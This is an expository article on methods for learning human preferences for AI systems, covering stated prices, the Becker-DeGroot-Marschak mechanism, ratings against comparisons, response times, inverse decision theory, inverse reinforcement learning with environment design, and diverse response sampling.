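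The researchers also trained Mistral-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, on the full dataset, with and without the amounts labellers would pay. The model trained with the amounts favoured the labeller's choice in 51.6% of test comparisons, against 51.1% for the model trained without them. When each comparison was weighted by the amount the labeller would pay, the scores were 56.7% and 52.8%. The model trained with the amounts did worse on differences of style, at 55.6% against 66.7%. The researchers wanted this trade-off, because training can't satisfy every comparison and the amounts direct it towards those labellers would pay most for. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of how often a model's answers beat GPT-4's, the win rate rose from 3.8% to 5.9%. Both rates are low and the model is small, so the experiment is weak evidence about whether the method would help a leading developer.

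### Objections to prices

The labellers never paid the amounts they named. Whitfill and Slocum cite a 2005 meta-analysis to argue that hypothetical and real payments usually don't differ much. *Artificial Aesthetics* (2026), a study of how people value AI-written text, argues instead that surveys predict behaviour poorly because respondents give up nothing by answering. For training, however, only the relative sizes of the amounts matter. If a labeller doubles every amount, dividing by two removes the error. Uneven exaggeration does harm, for example when a labeller names large sums for safety improvements because doing so seems responsible.

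The amounts people name also depend on their wealth. A student and a surgeon may care equally about an accurate answer but name very different sums. Whitfill and Slocum divide each labeller's amounts by the standard deviation of those amounts, so that everyone's answers have the same spread. This removes differences due to wealth, but it also removes real differences in how much people care. The method also assumes that each extra dollar is worth the same to a given labeller, which is reasonable for a few dollars but less so for a month's rent.

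Whitfill and Slocum avoid part of the problem by treating the labellers as stand-ins for a single developer, whose preferences the model should follow. But in a small check, the labellers agreed with one another only about 67% of the time. To weigh different people's interests against each other, a designer needs a measure that is comparable between them. Economists have proposed equivalent income, which is the income that would leave a person as well off as she is now if other aspects of her life, such as her health, were at a reference level. Da Costa, Fleurbaey and colleagues (*Preference Elicitation Methods and Equivalent Income*, 2026) report that few studies have applied it, mainly because it requires a lot of data about each person's preferences.

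### Giving people a reason to name an honest price

If the designer can sell the product, the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak mechanism, published in 1964, makes an honest price the best answer. The person states the most she would pay, and a computer then draws a price at random. If her bid is at least as high as the drawn price, she buys the product at that price rather than her bid. Otherwise she pays nothing and gets nothing.

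Suppose access to an AI model is worth $6 to her. If she bids $9 and the price is $8, she pays $8 for something worth $6. If she bids $4 and the price is $5, she misses a purchase that would have left her $1 better off. Her bid determines whether she buys but not the price, so she can't gain by bidding more or less than $6. The mechanism closely resembles the random draw that Kumar uses to elicit a list of acceptable products. In effect, she states which prices she would accept, and the computer picks one price to act on.

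The reward for honesty is small, though. Let the price be equally likely to fall anywhere between $0 and $15. Her expected gain from a bid of b dollars is

(6b − b²/2) / 15.

An honest bid of $6 gives an expected gain of $1.20, compared with $1.07 for a bid of $4 and $0.90 for a bid of $9. A bid that misses the true value by d dollars lowers the expected gain by d²/30 dollars, which is about three cents for a miss of $1. Someone who finds the rules confusing, or who bids low out of habit, therefore loses very little.

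That also gives people little reason to find out what the product is worth to them. *Eliciting Informed Preferences* (2025) proves that the mechanism can produce poor estimates when people have to gather information before they know their own value. Someone who bids honestly for an unfamiliar AI model may therefore only be guessing what it is worth to them.

Several recent studies of AI have used the mechanism, with varying amounts of real money at stake. *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026) let participants bid experimental coins for a label identifying AI systems with weak data security, and told them that an honest bid was in their interest. *Artificial Aesthetics* gave participants a $15 bonus to bid with but did not carry out the payments, so the bids were effectively hypothetical. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) explained the mechanism, tested people's understanding of it,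 and then asked for hypothetical bids of up to $10 for a weekly subscription to each of four AI models.

Single responses would be harder to sell than subscriptions, because a labeller who has read both responses already has the better one and no reason to pay for it. A designer could instead sell a week's use of one model over another, but would then learn how much the labeller values the whole model rather than any one improvement.

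### Ratings and rankings against comparisons

Ratings would be the most informative answers if people could report the exact utility of each outcome, because a designer would then know the order, the differences and the zero point without any gambles or prices. But people don't have such a number to report, and they use scales differently, so one person may give a 4 out of 5 where another would give a 3 for the same thing. Whitfill and Slocum also point out that a score of 5 doesn't mean five times as good as a score of 1. Whether a designer should prefer ratings or comparisons therefore depends on how people use them in practice.

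Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, asked fifteen experts, five for each of three kinds of Chinese painting, to rate 150 paintings from 1 to 5 on qualities such as composition and brush technique. The same experts also compared pairs of these paintings on the same qualities. The researchers turned each expert's answers into a ranking and measured how well the rankings agreed, on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). Agreement was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings, and it was higher for comparisons in 14 of 15 combinations of painting type and quality. The experts made 45,900 comparisons and only 3,750 ratings, which could have explained the difference, but comparisons still produced more agreement when the researchers equalised the number of judgements.

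The comparisons showed how the paintings ranked within their own category, but not how good they were. So the researchers took the paintings whose ratings the experts agreed on and used them as fixed points for converting the ranking into scores from 1 to 5. Two statistical methods then gave nearly the same scores, with an average gap of 0.157. Without the fixed points, the average gap was 0.282. Combining comparisons with ratings should also help whenever a designer needs to know whether an option is good enough, because someone who dislikes two flights can still say which is less bad.

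Comparisons also worked better than scores when lawyers judged legal responses. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to write responses to 30 legal tasks at three intended levels of quality. Practising lawyers either compared two responses or scored one against a long, detailed checklist. The correlation between the intended order and the order recovered from their judgements was 0.908 for comparisons and 0.150 for scores, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. Comparisons also took less than half as long. The gap was smaller for individual judgements, where comparisons put the better response ahead 66.9% of the time and scores did so 54.2% of the time. The study did not test quick overall ratings, and its results do not measure one benefit of checklists, which is that they show why one response scored higher.

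The time saved depends on the task. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) found no significant difference in speed between comparing captions and rating them from 1 to 5. Rating a caption took about ten seconds, much of it spent reading. Raters agreed with each other more when they compared. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) also found little difference in time with long responses. Annotators took 419 seconds on average to choose between two responses, and 455 when they also marked the passages they liked and disliked. A more detailed question adds little time once someone has read two long responses, which fits the small increase Whitfill and Slocum's labellers reported.

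Thumbs-up ratings can be worth collecting even if they are less accurate than comparisons, because the person has to read only one response. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) models the choice between the two when they differ in accuracy and effort, and the aim is to find the best few items on a small budget. In this model, both kinds of answer depend on the same underlying utilities, so the designer can mix them.

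Someone who ranks four responses supplies six comparisons after reading each response once. The answer is still ordinal, however. Six separate comparisons might also show that a person prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, which would warn the designer that some answers were careless. A ranking can't contain such a contradiction, so the designer would miss that warning.

Kirk and colleagues collected rankings, ratings and bids from the same 530 people, so their results show how much the formats agree. Each person talked to four models: a generic one, one trained on many people's preferences, one trained to fit the individual, and one given a description of the user in its prompt. In aggregate, people put the models in the same order in every format, but individuals were less consistent. A person's highest-rated model was also their top-ranked model only 68.8% of the time, even though they gave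 both answers in the same sitting. Ratings and bids agreed on the top model 72.3% of the time. Some of the mismatches may be real reversals of preference between formats, but ties and inattention would also produce them.

Ratings detected one difference that rankings missed. On a scale from 0 to 100, people rated the individually trained model 1.46 points above the model trained on everyone's preferences, a small but statistically significant gap. The difference in how often people ranked each model first was not significant. A fine scale lets people record slight preferences, which become detectable when averaged over thousands of conversations.

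### Graded comparisons

A graded comparison asks which option is better and whether it is slightly or much better. It is still easy to answer, and it gives some information about the strength of the preference. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) shows how valuable this extra information can be when each person answers only one question.

Suppose half the people in one population want long answers, half want short ones, and nobody cares about tone. In a second population, half want formal answers, half want casual ones, and nobody cares about length. If each person chooses once between two answers that differ in length, the choices split evenly in both populations, in the first because people disagree and in the second because they have almost no preference. A question about tone also splits both populations evenly, so the designer can't tell them apart.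 But if the question is whether the longer answer is much better, half of the first population says yes and almost nobody in the second does.

Ge and colleagues assume that a person's utility is linear in the features of an answer and that everyone's preferences have the same overall strength. They prove that one plain comparison per person is then enough to find the answer with the highest average utility, but not to measure how much people's utilities differ. One graded comparison per person, or two plain ones, identifies the whole distribution of preferences in the population. That distribution matters to a developer who would accept a slightly lower average utility to avoid an answer that half the users hate.

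The proof for graded comparisons also assumes that everyone draws the line between "slightly" and "much" at the same point. Some people call everything "much better", and a designer would mistake their way of talking for strong preferences. Two plain comparisons avoid this problem and are probably the safer choice if people will answer twice.

Some evidence suggests that stronger preferences are more stable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared chatbot responses written with and without access to memories about them. Ten of them repeated their comparisons three days later. They preferred the same response in 34 of the 46 cases where they had first called it much better (73.9%), and in 17 of the 29 cases where they had called it slightly better (58.6%). With so few comparisons, the gap could be due to chance. The researchers nevertheless tested their models only on the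 "much better" judgments. That makes sense for getting cleaner labels, but it removes the close cases in which an AI system most needs guidance.

Developers often collect graded answers and then discard the grades. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the most common practice is to record only which response won. The developers of Llama 2, a language model from Meta, used the grades by requiring a larger difference in reward for a stronger preference. With r(c) for the reward of the chosen response, r(d) for the reward of the rejected one and m for the margin, the loss for each comparison was

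−log σ(r(c) − r(d) − m),

where σ is the logistic function. If annotators scored the responses 5 and 2, for example, m could be 3. Llama 3's developers dropped the margin after finding that it helped less as training grew.

Kaufmann and colleagues tested ResponseRank, a method that uses the grades without assuming that one person's "clear" preference is as strong as another's. It sorts each annotator's comparisons by apparent strength and trains the reward model to give stronger preferences larger differences in reward. On a dataset with answers from 227 crowdworkers, ResponseRank with the stated grades scored 0.6 percentage points higher than the Bradley-Terry model on a standard test of reward models, but the difference was not statistically significant.

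Four people had judged each pair of responses, and treating unanimous judgements as stronger than split ones raised the score by 3.0 points. Agreement was evidently a more reliable guide for the reward model than asking people to grade their own answers. But it requires four annotators for each pair, and it doesn't measure how strong anyone's preference is, since four people can agree about a trivial spelling mistake.

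### Response times

The time someone takes to choose is a free measure of strength, in principle. People tend to decide faster when one option is clearly better. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, use a standard account of this pattern, the drift-diffusion model. As the person thinks, evidence builds up in favour of one option or the other, with random fluctuations. She chooses when the total reaches a threshold on either side. If r is the difference in reward between the options, the evidence after time t is

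E(t) = r × t + random noise.

With the thresholds at +1 and −1, the chance of choosing the better option follows a Bradley-Terry formula, 1 / (1 + exp(−2r)). The model also predicts the average time. Score each choice Y as +1 or −1 and write T for the time taken. Then

r = (average of Y) / (average of T).

Response times are most useful when choices are nearly certain. At a reward difference of 3, the person picks the better option 99.8% of the time, and at a difference of 6, more than 99.99%. Telling these two differences apart from choices alone would take hundreds of repetitions, but the average decision time falls by half, from 0.33 to 0.17 in the model's units. For linear reward functions, Sawarni and colleagues prove that the error from using choices alone grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, and that adding response times avoids this exponential growth. *In-Context Reward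 Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) uses the same kind of model to show that response times can let an AI system adapt to a new person's reward function when choices alone would not be enough.

Sawarni and colleagues tested their method on response times simulated from the drift-diffusion model, so the tests couldn't show whether real people fit the model. Kaufmann and colleagues also found an improvement with simulated times, but the real times in the crowdworkers' data were not a useful signal of preference strength. The workers had also been grading and explaining their choices, so the recorded times included much more than the decision. Reading adds more time, depending on the length of the text. Even a clean measurement would have the weakness that Whitfill and Slocum find in choice rates, because people can spot a spelling error as quickly as dangerous advice. Response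 times look more promising for the travel assistant, whose user can quickly read two prices and two arrival times.

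## Choosing decisions whose right answer is uncertain

The standard gamble gets cardinal information from an artificial choice between a sure thing and a lottery. Many ordinary decisions are similar because people must act before they know the facts. A government may have to decide whether to quarantine a traveller with symptoms but no test result, or a jury whether to convict on circumstantial evidence. Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, prove that such decisions can reveal how someone weighs one kind of mistake against another, and that clear-cut decisions cannot. Their framework, inverse decision theory, comes from work in the mid-2000s on how doctors decide whom to treat. Their paper added the first analysis of how many decisions an observer needs to see.

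### From four costs to one threshold

Their main example is an emergency doctor who has to decide whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. There are four possible outcomes, and the doctor's values give each one a cost. For illustration, let the costs be:

| | Heart attack | No heart attack |
|---|---|---|
| Treat | 2 | 1 |
| Don't treat | 11 | 0 |

Only the cost of being wrong affects the decision. Treating a healthy patient costs 1 more than sending the patient home, and missing a heart attack costs 9 more than treating it. The loss parameter, c, is the first difference as a share of the two together:

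c = 1 / (1 + 9) = 0.1.

Laidlaw and Russell prove that any four costs reduce to a single number c between 0 and 1, as long as the right decision always costs less than the wrong one. An unnecessary treatment then costs c, a missed heart attack costs 1 − c, and correct decisions cost nothing.

Let q be the probability of a heart attack given everything the doctor can observe. Treating has an expected cost of c(1 − q), and not treating has an expected cost of (1 − c)q. Treating is at least as good when

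c(1 − q) ≤ (1 − c)q, which simplifies to q ≥ c.

A doctor with a c of 0.1 treats anyone whose risk is at least 10%. A colleague who thinks the two mistakes are equally bad has a c of 0.5 and treats only people whose risk is at least 50%.

Both doctors treat a patient who is certainly having a heart attack and send home one who certainly isn't. Every doctor with a c between 0 and 1 would do the same, so these decisions reveal nothing about c, however many we observe. The two doctors would decide differently about a patient with a 30% risk. If a doctor treats a patient with a 12% risk and sends home one with an 8% risk, that doctor's c must lie between 0.08 and 0.12.

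This works even if neither doctor makes a mistake, because the probabilities provide the scale, as prices did when the travel assistant asked about the value of an hour.

### How many decisions an observer needs

An observer who can't choose the patients has to wait for borderline cases. Laidlaw and Russell's estimate is any value of c that agrees with every decision so far. They prove that this estimate is within ε of the true c, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

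m ≥ log(2/δ) / (p_c ε).

The logarithm is natural, and the symbols mean:

- m: the number of decisions observed
- ε: the largest acceptable error in c
- δ: the acceptable chance of a larger error
- p_c: how common borderline cases are. A share of at least p_c × ε of all cases must have a q within ε above c, and at least the same share must have a q within ε below it.

The observer succeeds if the sample includes at least one case from the band just above c and one from the band just below. The chance that m cases all miss a given band is at most (1 − p_c ε)^m, which is no more than exp(−m p_c ε). The bound on m makes this at most δ/2 for each band, so the chance of missing either is at most δ.

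If patients' risks are spread evenly between 0 and 1, p_c is 1. With ε and δ both at 0.05, the observer needs log(40)/0.05 ≈ 73.8 decisions, which rounds up to 74. In a real emergency department, most patients with chest pain may be far from the threshold. If borderline cases are a tenth as common, the observer needs 738 decisions.

An error of 0.05 is also larger than it seems. If the true c is 0.1, the estimate could be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.15, implying that a missed heart attack is anywhere from about 19 to 6 times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. Reducing the error to 0.01 takes 369 decisions when the risks are evenly spread and 3,689 when their density is a tenth of that.

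No other method can do much better in general. Laidlaw and Russell prove that for every method there is a decision problem in which fewer than

log(1/(2δ)) / (8 p_c ε)

decisions leave more than a δ chance of an error of at least ε. With the same numbers, this lower bound is 6 decisions for evenly spread risks and 58 for a tenth of the density. The two bounds differ by a factor of about 13, but they depend on ε and p_c in the same way.

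The lower bound comes from comparing two doctors, one with a c of 0.45 and the other with 0.55. They make the same decision about every patient whose risk is outside the gap between those values, so an observer who sees only those patients can't tell the doctors apart. If every case is clear-cut, no patient's risk falls inside the gap. Laidlaw and Russell conclude that without uncertainty, for any ε below 1/4, every method has some value of c that it misses by at least ε at least half the time, however large the sample.

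### Doctors who ignore some of the evidence

A busy doctor might check a patient's blood pressure and heart rate but not the ECG, a recording of the heart's electrical activity. Suppose the first two alone suggest a 5% risk of a heart attack, the ECG raises it to 90%, and the doctor sends the patient home. An observer who assumes the doctor used the ECG will conclude that c is above 0.9, and therefore that the doctor considers an unnecessary treatment more than nine times as bad as a missed heart attack. If the doctor never looked at the ECG, the decision shows only that c is above 0.05.

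An observer who knows which evidence the doctor uses can recalculate each patient's risk from that evidence alone. The doctor's decisions then follow a threshold at c again, and the same bound on m applies, with p_c now describing the recalculated risks. Laidlaw and Russell's proof also covers other restrictions on how a doctor decides, as long as raising c only ever changes decisions from treating to not treating.

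It is harder when the observer doesn't know what the doctor ignores. The observer can look for patients who are alike in blood pressure and heart rate but have different ECGs, and check whether the doctor treats them differently. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the number of decisions that suffices is now of the order

(α/ε + 1/ε²) × (d + log(1/δ)) / p_c.

Here d measures how varied the possible decision rules are. The α comes from an extra condition, roughly that if a different set of evidence could explain the doctor's decisions almost as well at the true c, it could also do so at nearby values of c. Laidlaw and Russell give a case where this condition fails and c can't be identified.

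Because of the 1/ε² term, halving the error can take about four times as many decisions, rather than twice as many. The researchers prove that some problems require this. If the doctor relies on just a few items in the medical record, then under suitable conditions the number of decisions needed grows only with the logarithm of the total number of items.

Laidlaw and Russell prove that assuming the doctor's decisions are close to the best possible, without saying how they fall short, isn't enough to determine c. When borderline patients are rare, misjudging all of them adds little to the doctor's average loss, so a nearly optimal doctor could have a threshold well away from c.

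### Testing whether a doctor treats groups differently

An observer can estimate c separately for different groups, such as patients with and without insurance. Group calibration is a fairness criterion that requires decisions to follow a single threshold on some score, and patients with the same score to be equally likely to be ill regardless of group. Laidlaw and Russell prove that decisions satisfy this criterion if c is the same for both groups, and violate it if c differs and some patients have risks between the two groups' thresholds.

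A simpler test would compare how often treated patients turn out to be ill, but it can mislead. For example, a doctor might treat everyone whose risk is at least 10%. Most of the treated insured patients have a risk of about 12%. Uninsured patients come in only when they feel terrible, so those who are treated have a risk of about 60%. A much larger share of them turn out to be ill, which makes it look as if the doctor requires stronger evidence before treating uninsured patients. Estimating c would show that the threshold is the same for both groups.

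The test needs enough borderline cases in each group. If one patient in ten is uninsured, observing 74 uninsured patients means following about 740 patients in all. The test also needs accurate risk estimates for both groups. If uninsured patients' records lack earlier test results that the doctor learned about by asking, the observer could mistake the effect of the missing results for discrimination.

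### Mistaking beliefs for values

All these theorems assume that the observer knows each patient's probability of illness. Laidlaw and Russell acknowledge that this is rarely true and point to statistical methods for estimating the probability. But a doctor can see that a patient is grey and sweating, which the record may not mention. If the doctor treats at 10% and the observer's model puts the same patients' risk at 20%, the observer will estimate c at 0.2 and conclude that the doctor considers a missed heart attack 4 times as bad as an unnecessary treatment, when the correct figure is 9. Observing more decisions will reduce the uncertainty in this estimate but won't correct the error.

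The doctor may also misjudge the risk, acting on a probability w(q) when the true probability is q. The doctor treats when w(q) ≥ c, so the observed threshold is the q at which w(q) = c. If c is 0.1 but the doctor reacts to a 5% risk as if it were 10%, the observed threshold is 5%, and the observer infers that a missed heart attack is 19 times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. Observing more decisions of this kind can't correct the error, because any threshold is consistent with any c under some distortion w.

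The two explanations imply different policies for an AI system with accurate probabilities. If the doctor has misjudged the risk, the system should treat at 10%, because copying the 5% threshold would copy the misjudgement. Asking the doctor to estimate the risk for a few patients would help detect such a misjudgement. It wouldn't detect the distortion described by prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's 1979 account of choice under risk. In that account, people can give a small probability too much weight even when they know it exactly. Laidlaw and Russell assume that people minimise their expected loss, and leave prospect theory to future work.

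Risk aversion causes a similar confusion. Suppose the travel assistant's user can pay $20 extra for a flexible ticket, and would otherwise lose a $200 fare if her plans changed. Buying the flexible ticket minimises her average loss in dollars when the chance of a change is at least 10%, but she buys it whenever the chance is above 5%. An assistant that assumes she cares only about average losses will infer that a change of plans costs her $400, perhaps because of the trouble it causes. But she may simply dislike risking $200.

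Expected utility can describe this kind of risk aversion by making a $200 loss 20 times as bad for her as a $20 loss. A c of 0.05 is then correct, but converting it into dollars as if every dollar mattered equally is a mistake. An assistant that made this mistake might spend $350 to rescue the trip once her plans had changed, although she would rather lose the $200. Asking her what she would pay if her plans had definitely changed would expose the error.

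Even if c is accurate, it describes the decision-maker's values, which may not be the ones an AI system should adopt. For example, a doctor who fears being sued for missing a heart attack will treat patients at a lower risk of heart attack than the patients might choose.

### Described and experienced risks

Instead of waiting for borderline patients, a designer could write hypothetical ones with stated risks. If each case halves the remaining range, four error-free answers are enough to estimate c to within 0.05, compared with 74 observed decisions. Laidlaw and Russell nevertheless see an advantage in observation because of the description-experience gap, which Ralph Hertwig and Ido Erev reviewed in 2009. People tend to give rare outcomes too much weight when they read the odds of a gamble, and too little when they learn the odds from experience.

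One reason is that small samples often contain no rare events. An outcome with a 5% chance never occurs in about 36% of samples of 20 cases. A doctor who has sent home 20 patients with this risk without incident may feel the risk is negligible, but give it a lot of weight when a questionnaire states it as 5%. The written cases would then suggest a lower c than the doctor's decisions on the ward.

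The gap is a good reason to prefer observation for predicting what the doctor will do at work. It is a weaker reason to treat observed decisions as the better guide to the doctor's values, since experience can also distort how much weight the doctor gives a rare event. If the two methods give different thresholds, at least one of them reflects something besides the doctor's values.

### Sequences of actions

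Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from sequences of actions, such as those involved in driving to work, where each action affects what the person can do next. Inverse decision theory is a special case in which each decision stands alone. Laidlaw and Russell expect their findings to carry over to sequences but have not proved it.

Someone who walks through a park to a café every morning may like the park or just find it the quickest way there. She may love the café or choose it because it is the nearest. Watching her take the same walk for a year won't settle either question. If a quicker street opens and she keeps walking through the park, she probably likes the park. If the café closes, her next choice shows which other cafés she likes.

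Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, identify the two things that stay unknown about a person's reward function if the environment and the distribution of starting points never change. The first is the reward for anything the person never does. The second is any adjustment to the reward function that cancels out over time, like those that comparisons of complete trajectories could not detect. Whether an adjustment cancels out depends on where actions lead, so one that has no effect in one environment will usually change behaviour in another. Observing the person in varied environments therefore helps to identify the reward function. According to Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, earlier work showed that as few as two sufficiently different environments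 can resolve the ambiguity.

Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, calculate how quickly an experimenter could learn a person's rewards if free to design any task. In each state, the person can either stay or move to a reference state with a reward of zero. The experimenter adds a known bonus or penalty for staying, and the person's choice shows whether the total reward for staying is above or below zero. By choosing each bonus or penalty to halve the range of possible rewards, the experimenter can estimate a reward between −1 and 1 to within 0.05 after five demonstrations. The number of demonstrations needed doesn't grow with the number of states, because each demonstration covers all of them. But the person has to show what she would do in every state, and few real environments can be changed this freely.

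Amin and colleagues also consider tasks that the agent can't choose. The agent proposes a plan for each task, and the person demonstrates a better one whenever the plan falls short by more than ε. With d features in the reward function, the agent needs at most

2d(d + 1) × log(4√d / ε)

corrections. For ten features and an ε of 0.05, that is about 1,200, a guarantee that holds even for the least helpful sequence of tasks. The agent may still never learn the full reward function. If the same task keeps coming up, one demonstration teaches it what to do, and it learns nothing more. Some environments also hide a value completely. If every route to work crosses the same toll bridge, a driver's choice of route can't reveal how much she minds paying tolls.

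Asking for another kind of feedback doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) consider demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and emergency stops. They prove that even unlimited feedback in one environment leaves the reward ambiguous if a second environment allows a difference between outcomes that the first does not. In an example with two grid layouts, a reward function learned in the first layout also works in the second, but one learned in the second can fail in the first. A designer who can use only one environment should therefore consider which will reveal more.

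### Designing the environment

Changing an environment often takes less time than collecting another demonstration. A driving simulator can switch from dry roads to ice in seconds, but a person has to spend time on each drive. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) proposed that an experimenter with a limited set of environments should pick those that rule out the most remaining reward functions. *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar et al., 2025) used information gain to choose demonstrations in small simulated grids. This reduced uncertainty about the reward and improved the behaviour of the agent that learned from the demonstrations.

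Reducing uncertainty can waste demonstrations on parts of the reward function that never affect a decision. Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead choose the environment where acting on current knowledge would cost the most. For each environment T, they consider the best plan π that an agent could make under its current beliefs about the reward function R, and calculate how far it would fall short, on average, of a plan made with full knowledge of R. They then pick the environment with the largest shortfall:

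max over T of [ min over π of the average over R of (V*(R, T) − V(π, R, T)) ],

where V* is the best achievable value and V is the value of the plan.

One example is a maze with three goals and some squares of lava. In a fixed maze, the demonstrator always goes to the nearest goal and reveals nothing about the other two. The algorithm adds walls that make other goals or routes worth choosing. After three mazes, with two demonstrations in each, it had located all three goals and all the strips of lava. Neither a fixed maze nor randomly generated ones revealed all the goals.

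The advantage over random choice was less consistent in four continuous control tasks, such as making a simulated body swim or hop. Kleine Buening and colleagues tested the learned reward functions in environments the demonstrator had never entered, on a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is expert performance. Carefully chosen environments did better than random ones in a maze (71 against 53) and in swimming (69 against 53), but slightly worse in hopping (52 against 56) and running (35 against 40). Learning from a single environment scored lowest in every task, between 16 and 52, so varying the environments helped more reliably than selecting them carefully.

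Villin and colleagues' algorithm chooses the environment for each demonstration. It first cycles through all the environments to get a rough estimate. It then estimates how much the best behaviour in each environment would change if the reward function were slightly different, and chooses the environment most sensitive to whatever earlier demonstrations have left uncertain. The researchers prove that, after the first phase, the algorithm's worst error across the available environments shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. No number of demonstrations removes errors about rewards that none of the available environments can reveal.

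In their experiments, selection made no difference when all the environments revealed the same things, and little when they were all about equally different. When some environments were nearly redundant and others unusual, a version that skipped the first phase had a worst-case loss in new environments about a third lower than taking turns, and about a quarter lower than Kleine Buening and colleagues' method. With 100 random mazes to choose from, it needed 20 demonstrations to do as well as taking turns did with 100. This version performed best, but the proof doesn't cover it.

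The algorithm often chose mazes in which the demonstrator couldn't reach any goal. Kleine Buening and colleagues had dismissed such mazes as uninformative, but Villin and colleagues' simulated demonstrator wanders at random when it can't reach a goal, which reveals that all the squares it can reach are equally good. A person in the same maze might stand still, and an algorithm that assumes random wandering could then infer that she likes the square she is standing on.

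## Choosing the options people are offered

A designer who asks questions can skip the maze and write the options directly. What the answers can reveal then depends on how the options differ. If a person's utility function is linear, her preference between A and B depends on

u(A) − u(B) = w₁(a₁ − b₁) + w₂(a₂ − b₂) + …,

where a₁ and b₁ are the two options' scores on the first feature and w₁ is the weight she gives it. If two flights take equally long, the term for travel time is zero. She could choose between them a thousand times without revealing what an hour is worth to her.

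Features that always change together cause a similar problem. If the faster flight is always on the nicer airline, her choices show only the combined value of speed and airline. To learn every weight, the designer needs option sets in which each feature sometimes changes independently of the others. Conjoint analysts plan for this when they select product profiles, but developers of language models often let the variation depend on whatever responses the models generate.

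### What language models leave out

Suppose someone tells a chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some users would like an answer that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* that annotators can't express a preference for the faith-based answer if every response they see is secular. To find out how often this happens, they compared what people choose with what models write.

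The researchers wrote 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel recommendations or a wedding toast. For each prompt they hand-picked three model-written responses, two reflecting opposite values and one balanced, and added the default response of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people, with nationally representative samples from the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of the prompts and picked a favourite response to each.

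Most of the prompts tested one of two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel had found in worldwide surveys of values. The first runs from traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, to secular-rational ones. The second runs from survival values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to self-expression. A person scored 0 for choosing a traditional response, 0.5 for a balanced one and 1 for a secular-rational one, and the researchers averaged these scores. They scored survival and self-expression the same way. They then had 21 language models answer the same prompts freely and used GPT-4o to score the answers on the same scales.

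People within each country varied widely on both dimensions, while nearly all the models' English answers leaned towards secular-rational and self-expression values. Only 41% of people scored at or above the lowest model score on both dimensions. Some of the variation between people is probably noise, because each person saw only about seven prompts per dimension. Choosing at random among the three hand-picked responses seven times would produce average scores with a standard deviation of about 0.15. The models are also old by now, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, so current models may behave differently.

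Annotators usually see at most four responses. When a model wrote four responses independently, the set included at least one traditional response only 15% of the time, on average across models, and at least one survival response 30% of the time. Making the models choose their words more randomly did not reliably help.

### Asking for responses that differ

Showing people more responses would be impractical. If each response has an independent 4% chance of being traditional, a set of four has about a 15% chance (1 − 0.96⁴) of including at least one. Raising that to 60% would take 23 responses, far more than most people would want to read.

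Zhang and colleagues instead propose negatively-correlated sampling, in which including one kind of response makes similar ones less likely in the same set. They ask one model to write four responses at once that "represent diverse values". The share of sets with a traditional response rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival response from 30% to 53%, although the instruction mentioned neither.

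The researchers then tested whether better option sets help a model learn a preference. They took prompts from PRISM, an existing dataset of conversations, and obtained responses in three ways: independently from one model, independently from 21 models, and by negatively-correlated sampling from one model. GPT-4o chose the response that best fitted a given value, and the researchers trained models on its choices. Finally, GPT-4o judged how often the trained model's answers fitted the value better than the original model's, with 50% meaning no change. These were the win rates for a small Llama model trained with DPO:

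| Value to be learned | One model, independent | 21 models, independent | One model, negatively correlated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 52.8% | 52.7% | 70.1% |
| Traditional | 48.9% | 56.3% | 81.2% |
| Self-expression | 67.6% | 63.2% | 95.8% |
| Survival | 50.9% | 61.6% | 80.8% |

Across three fine-tuning methods and two model sizes, win rates ranged from 55% to 96% with negatively correlated sampling and from 50% to 65% with the 21 models' responses. Gains were smallest for secular-rational values, perhaps because the models already leaned that way. A fourth method, which put ten examples in the prompt instead of training the model, gave mixed results. For survival values, the smaller model did worse with the negatively correlated examples (43%) than with the 21 models' responses (49%).

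GPT-4o made the choices in this experiment in place of people. On 120 comparisons that the researchers labelled by hand, it agreed with their labels 85.8% of the time about traditional and secular-rational values and 78.3% of the time about survival and self-expression. Zhang and colleagues reply that the same judge set the target and measured the result, so the test still shows which option sets let a model learn the judge's preferences. That is a fair defence of the comparison between option sets, but it doesn't show whether users would find the trained models closer to their own values.

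The researchers also acknowledge that two dimensions are better suited to showing that a sampling method fails than to showing that one works. If independent sampling misses differences this broad, it probably misses others, but a method that captures these two may still miss a third. They used negatively-correlated sampling to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined how much the responses in the dataset's English portion agreed with the user, and found that the two responses agreed equally in 67.8% of the pairs. Those pairs can't show whether people like being agreed with, even if the responses differ widely in other values.

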